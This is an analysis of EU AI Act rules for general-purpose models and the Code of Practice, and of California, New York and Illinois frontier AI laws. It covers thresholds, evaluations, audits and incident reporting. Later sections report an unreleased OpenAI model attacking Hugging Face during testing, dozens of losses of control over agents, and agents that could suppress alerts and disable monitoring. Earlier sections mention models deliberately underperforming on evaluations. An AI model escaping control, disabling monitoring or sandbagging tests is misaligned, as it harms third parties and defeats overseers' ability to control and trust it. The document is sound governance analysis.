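The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, which left no obvious place for a model with hundreds of uses. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted specific duties for the models behind such products. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the Parliament's research service.

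In November 2023, with the talks almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The French and German governments hoped that their countries' young developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, could compete with American companies. In December, negotiators agreed to keep the idea of a code but back it with legal duties. Both companies have since signed the code.

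The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The Act defines "systemic risk" as the risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

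A developer can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and it can adjust the threshold without a new law.

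The threshold is easy to apply because developers know before training ends roughly how much computation they will use. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, including some that were no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

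Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

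Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. But Article 55 doesn't list the dangers to test for, define an unacceptable result, or specify whether the testers must be independent.

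### The legal status of the code

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill these gaps. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety chapter with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The code was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

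Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two benefits, a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could in principle follow every measure and still break the law. A harmonised standard would protect it better, because only such standards give a presumption of conformity (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

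A provider that doesn't sign the code still has all the duties in the Act. It must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences. The Commission also warned that the provider should expect more requests for information, since the AI Office would know less about how it works.

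The Act originally let the Commission strengthen the code's status by approving it and giving it "general validity within the Union" (first version of Article 56(6), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The Act never specified whether approval would bind companies that had not signed the code. EU data-protection law uses the same phrase for codes that remain voluntary, so approval might have changed less than the phrase suggests.

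The European Commission never used this power. In its November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus, it asked legislators to remove the power, and the final text of July 2026 did so. The Commission must still monitor the code and publish its view of whether the code is adequate.

The Commission has one remaining power to impose binding detail. Under *Article 56*, paragraph 9, it may set common rules for all providers if a code is late or the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have already found this code adequate, so the Commission could replace it with its own rules only if the AI Office found it inadequate in a later review.

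### Could a harmonised standard replace it?

The Act lets providers of systemic-risk models rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission can request such a standard under Article 40, but doesn't appear to have done so. Its existing request for standards covers only high-risk systems, as does the new request ordered by the Omnibus.

The first standard for high-risk systems took almost three and a half years from request to legal effect. At that pace, a standard for general-purpose models requested today would take effect in spring 2030. The Commission could also write common specifications for these models under Article 41, but it would have to request a standard first.

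Bureaucracy is only part of the reason for the delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that precise standards are difficult to write for a technology this new and complex, and that general-purpose models pose problems of their own. Standards writers would now have more to work from, such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which turns the code's safety chapter into a sample policy for an imaginary developer. A standard would move the drafting from a process that published its drafts to committees that keep theirs private.

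### What the safety chapter asks of a developer

The chapter's ten commitments cover a model's life from planning to retirement. First, the developer writes a safety framework. The Seoul commitments also called for one, but the code specifies much more of its content. The framework must set trigger points during training for quick extra tests and estimate when the developer will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and the review must list any times the developer failed to follow its own rules.

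The second commitment is to identify risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework three months before the code came out, but because it signed the code, it must assess manipulation again, at least for the AI Office.

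For each risk, the developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using model evaluations, expert interviews, incident records and risk scenarios. Evaluators must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The evaluations must also include some open-ended exploration, because fixed tests reveal only the problems their designers thought of.

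#### The decision to go ahead

The developer next decides whether the risks are acceptable. It defines "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of capability much like the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's framework. At least one tier must be above the current model's level, so that the developer has decided in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model.

At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the code's Measure 4.2, they may similarly "only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Both texts let the company set its own limits, but the code puts more conditions on the decision. The company must leave a safety margin for weak tests, safeguards that people may get around, and abilities that improve after the test. It must act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become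 unacceptable, and withdraw a released model if necessary. It must also give the AI Office a detailed justification, with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The Seoul text gave no authority the right to demand such a document.

The code also makes no exception for competition. Anthropic signed the code, so even if the company relied on the competition clause in its own 2026 policy, it would still have to persuade the AI Office that the risk itself was acceptable.

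#### Safeguards and security

Safeguards must hold up against people who try to break them. The code suggests filtering training data, monitoring use, and giving vetted users access first, but leaves the choice to the developer.

The code is more concrete on security. A developer must protect an unreleased model against, among others, a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also plan for insiders, such as senior managers and the AI model itself. This requirement is in some tension with Anthropic's decision two months earlier to exclude sophisticated insiders from its own security standard. These security measures don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

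#### The model report and who is responsible

Before release, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, gives the relevant test results and describes the safeguards and their limits. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can help show whether a low score means the model lacks an ability, refused the task or was tested with software that broke.

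For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed. If it changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must reassess the risks before releasing the new version. The public sees much less, since the company has to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. One way to comply is to put a senior executive in charge of monitoring risk who doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this measure needs more clarification than the others on governance, and provides a checklist. The report appeared more than a year after the duties began, so signatories initially had to work out for themselves how to assign responsibility.

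#### Reporting incidents

When a developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
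| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model in July 2026 would probably fall under the five-day rule, because the code covers incidents during development as well as after release. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, but a company must include relevant patterns of them when it reports a serious incident.

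### The example proposal under the code

The code comes closer to the testing half of the example proposal than any of the company commitments or private standards do. Cyberattacks are one of the four compulsory risks, and Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test for each systemic risk.

The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, have expertise in the particular risk, and be able to keep secrets. A body like Britain's AI Security Institute seems to qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that evaluators should get deep access, including to a model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which is the kind of test the code describes.

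The evaluators also need enough time. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, though not as a fixed minimum. By comparison, SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 16 business days before the model's release, and the British institute ran its network test over four days.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations, one of which is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't matter for the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, since it usually outscores its predecessor. But the exception is broader than the phrase "already proven comparably safe" in the Future of Life Institute's summary suggests, because the reference model need not have been assessed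 under the code. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before 10 July 2025, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exception covers a developer that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk and explain in the model report why it appointed no one. The exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but it could also make the requirement easy to avoid, because the developer runs the search and decides who is qualified.

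The code does not include a power to delay a model's release. The AI Office need not receive the model report until the day of release. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must say whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not include their results. Evaluators could therefore tell the developer that a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and the AI Office might not find out until after release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict or recall a model, but the code doesn't guarantee that it will receive the evidence in time to stop a release.

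Outside evaluators get stronger rights after a model is released. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft, in November 2024, would have given the authorities a larger part in testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes a clause that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final clause doesn't mention the AI Office and adds the two exceptions. But it specifies the access, time and expertise evaluators need, whereas a company could have interpreted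 the draft's "sufficient" in many ways.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators, which would have let outsiders measure whether a company was keeping each commitment. The chairs strengthened the reporting duties instead. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten, partly because the drafters merged some.

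The third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, and civil society groups protested. The final text left it off the list but requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. A company can still conclude that none of these risks to rights is systemic, which it can't do for the four risks on the compulsory list.

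### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, don't build frontier models, so they have no commitments under the safety chapter for now.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed the whole code but complained that parts of it might depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

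Meta refused outright to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

Copyright seems to have caused at least as much resistance as safety. The only company to accept just part of the code chose the safety chapter, and most of Google's complaints concerned matters outside that chapter.

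### Criticism from both sides

The code's clause on outside evaluators gives some support to Meta's claim that the code exceeds the Act. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't specify who must do it, and the Act's recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing". CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had objected to compulsory outside assessment in an earlier draft for this reason. But the code is voluntary, so a company that considers internal testing sufficient can decline to sign and make that case to the Commission. That case may be hard to make for a frontier model if the company's main competitors all use outside evaluators.

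CCIA Europe also said that the final code left signatories worse off than companies that stayed out, but the Commission holds that signing saves work. Both could be right about different companies, because a developer with a mature safety framework already does much of what the code requires, while a newcomer would have to build one from scratch.

A week before the code came out, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties because the rules were still unclear. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, even though companies had only three weeks to study the code. A year later, the high-risk rules still had no finished standards, and legislators postponed them. The duties for general-purpose models probably kept their original date partly because experts could write the code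 in nine months.

Safety groups had the opposite complaint. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, objected that the AI Office would see the most important information only once a model was on the market. The AI Office does learn of a model earlier, when its training crosses the threshold, and it receives the company's framework before release, but not the test results. The Act doesn't make release depend on anyone's approval, and a voluntary code could hardly have created a licence that legislators had not. But the code could have required companies to submit the report with those results two weeks before release, which would have made them wait without requiring approval.

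Critics also pointed out that companies still write their own definitions of acceptable risk. The drafters had no agreed limits to use instead, so they had companies define their limits in measurable terms and defend them to the AI Office. The Office can challenge those limits, but it must find experts who can do so.

Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model providers had better access to the chairs than other participants during the drafting process. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* confirms that providers got dedicated workshops, but also says that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. Some extra contact with providers was hard to avoid, because only they knew how they tested their models, but they also had the most to gain from a weak text.

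## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

Three American states have passed laws that build on developers' own safety frameworks, as the EU's code does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows penalties if they don't follow them. New York and Illinois copied most of the California text, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit. All three laws require less of developers than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

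### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop them. That comes close to the power of delay in the example proposal. The bill would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee development.

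Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he accepted that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He also said it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

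Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose evidence and the government checks it. The state could then use that evidence to write stricter rules later, if it needs them. Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

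### How SB 53 binds a developer to its own rules

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put much of the report into law. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53 places its main duty on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (statute text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass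 destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum standard, so a developer that rarely uses outside evaluators could describe that as its approach.

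The words "comply with" matter most in SB 53 because they make breaking a safety promise a violation in itself. Before SB 53, a state or federal authority that wanted to act on a broken promise generally had to show that the promise had deceived somebody. The attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

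A developer can still rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and disclose the change afterwards. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause shows how large such a change can be, although that promise was in the company's voluntary policy, not its separate compliance document.

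A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a frontier model. In that report, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can let a group like SecureBio test an unreleased model without having to publish the report.

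The example proposal could therefore become binding in California through a developer's own framework. If OpenAI's framework said it would not release a model until outside evaluators had tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks unaided, releasing one without that test would break the law. But OpenAI does not have to make that commitment, and the possible penalty for breaking it gives OpenAI a reason not to.

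### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version was stricter and, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

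Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment replaced the whole article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law, with some of the same definitions. The final version dropped the ban on dangerous deployments. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, the final figures listed by BillTrack50, a legislative database.

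When Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's bill in March 2025, it required a yearly independent audit. They removed the requirement before the June vote, so it was already gone when the bill reached Governor Hochul. Similarly, a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for an audit requirement and that neither law includes one.

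New York kept an office with general power to make rules, which California lacks. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, and it can add detail to the law without another vote of the legislature. For example, if it required frameworks to cover a particular test, developers might have to meet a state standard as well as their own. It probably won't be clear whether the new article allows such a requirement until the office tries to impose one.

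### The three laws compared

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a few months after New York's amendment. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share a core template. New York's final thresholds and deadlines, listed in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, match those in Illinois.

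| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
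| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

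Levi and colleagues still list a $100 million cost test and a 100-person harm threshold for New York. Both seem to come from the text the amendment repealed.

From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners. The requirement differs from a licence because the law gives the state emergency agency no grounds for refusing a developer that files. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

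All three laws also leave room for federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent incident reporting, which a developer may then choose to follow instead. A developer that chooses the federal document and fails to meet it violates state law, so a voluntary federal guideline could become enforceable without action by Congress. New York requires a developer that chooses the federal option to send the state the same reports at the same time. Illinois lets a federal document stand in for the whole act, but only if it also requires equivalent outside audits. None of these clauses would protect the state duties from federal preemption.

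### What the Illinois audit covers

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The audit clause only partly supports that description.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Section 10 contains the duties to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, report on internal use and avoid misleading statements. The required audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections, although Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of the act's obligations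 in general.

The auditor does not have to test a model. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a developer that followed its own procedures could pass even if its cyber test was too easy. The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to question the test itself, because a developer that calls a model safe based on a poor test may be making a misleading claim about catastrophic risk. However, an auditor may be reluctant to report this about a client.

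#### Independence and access

The auditor and the company it audits can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors are still writing theirs. The act doesn't create a register of approved auditors.

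In Illinois, the developer picks and pays the auditor. The state has no equivalent of the post-Enron ban on selling many other services to audit clients, so unless "financial interest" turns out to include consulting income, a firm could help design a developer's safety process and then audit it. Illinois also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for documents that would help a thief or a competitor, but they could make it hard for the auditor to support a critical finding later, because the evidence stays with the developer. The clause refers to materials and does not expressly provide for access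 to models or interviews with staff.

#### What the public sees

The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Readers can then tell an audit based on interviews and raw test results from one based on policy documents.

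Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and security details but has to describe the kind of information removed and explain why. The clause giving the two authorities access on request also provides only for a redacted version. Another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

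An audit that finds a breach brings no automatic penalty. The attorney general would have to sue over the breach. The framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first report on a full year of compliance will probably appear in 2029.

### Counting to 10^26

California and Illinois cover models by training compute and define it in the same words. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York sets the same compute threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those in both of the other laws.

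Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the California and Illinois laws cover the finished model. If the developer later builds a second product from the same base model, it has to count the base model's operations again.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If his figures include every stage of training that the statutes count, and not just the base model, then most of the Claude models released that year were not legally frontier models.

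The laws would still apply to Anthropic, because training even one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the main duties apply to individual models. A developer can release a model trained with less than 10^26 operations without a transparency report, however capable the model is. It also needn't apply its legally required framework to that model, and SB 53 only encourages it to report incidents involving the model. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

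Newsom objected to SB 1047 that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and the objection applies equally to SB 53, the law that replaced it. California's agencies, unlike the European Commission, can't adjust the threshold or designate a smaller model. But SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Kaplan's figures came out just before the first review was due.

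Another gap is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a large "teacher" model. The compute spent on the teacher does not clearly count towards the smaller model's total. New York's earlier text dealt with this directly, but the California and Illinois definitions do not mention it.

### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI has suggested a measure based on the model instead of the computers that trained it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its leaders, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

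A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p1 to pN are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Everyone would have to measure perplexity on the same text and correct for the different ways models divide it into tokens.

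Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last two objections follow largely from the first. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving the model that way. A developer could also game the measure by making the model slightly worse at predicting the test passages, with little loss of ability elsewhere.

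SB 53 requires California's reviewers, when they recommend a new definition, to consider whether it is simple, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell, if possible before training, if the law will cover them. Compute does well on simplicity and predictability, but outsiders have to estimate it or trust the developer's records, and Kaplan's correction suggests that their estimates have been poor. Perplexity would be easier to verify for anyone with access to the model's probabilities, but developers can predict it only approximately before training.

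Neither number measures danger directly. A legislature could keep compute as a first filter and also cover any model that matches the best covered models on a set of capability tests. Brundage and colleagues want something close to this. It would have covered the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute. Someone would have to maintain the tests, and none of the three states has given an agency that job.

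### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated High for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving at that level, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods.

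If an attorney general took a dispute like this to court, a judge would have to decide what the company had promised in a document that it wrote and can rewrite. SB 53 seems to have led to no penalties so far.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its monitoring and test environments.

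The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, even though SB 53 is aimed at developers that ignore their own policies and misdescribe their safeguards. The reason may be that SB 53 punishes violations with fines. Attorney General Bonta instead wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice.

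Public nuisance is a less predictable basis for a suit. Local governments in California used it successfully against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but a judge rejected a similar case against opioid makers in 2021. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

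The complaint also shows a weakness in SB 53's reporting rules. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of those incidents, because loss of control or theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

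The remaining category fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack meets this definition. The agents that OpenAI reported in October, which could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, seem closer to it. New York and Illinois set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but Illinois kept California's definition word for word, and the shorter deadline has no effect on incidents that developers don't have to report.

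Other states have also relied on general powers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers about the breach, and at most three of them could have had a frontier AI law.

### Should the states go further?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Cyber tests such as The Last Ones support this view, because they quickly stop being useful. Transparency also places little burden on the leading developers, most of which already publish frameworks and safety reports. An audit is more burdensome, and if it checks procedures against a vague framework, it may reassure the public without finding much.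 MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, so legislators evidently doubted that enough existed.

Companies also bear the cost of complying with differing state laws. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. But the state laws are fairly similar so far. A developer that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will probably meet most of the other two states' requirements.

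Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step and argue that California should go further by strengthening outside evaluation, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. One contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

The case for stricter duties has grown stronger since Newsom's veto. Newsom wanted evidence before the state imposed them, and by late 2026 a model had attacked another company during testing and a developer had admitted to dozens of other losses of control. Much of this evidence came from Hugging Face, outside investigators and subpoenas, or from disclosures that OpenAI chose to make. A law meant to produce evidence should at least require developers to report a loss of control even when it hurts nobody. Legislators could change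 the definition of a reportable incident to include such cases without deciding how safe a model must be.

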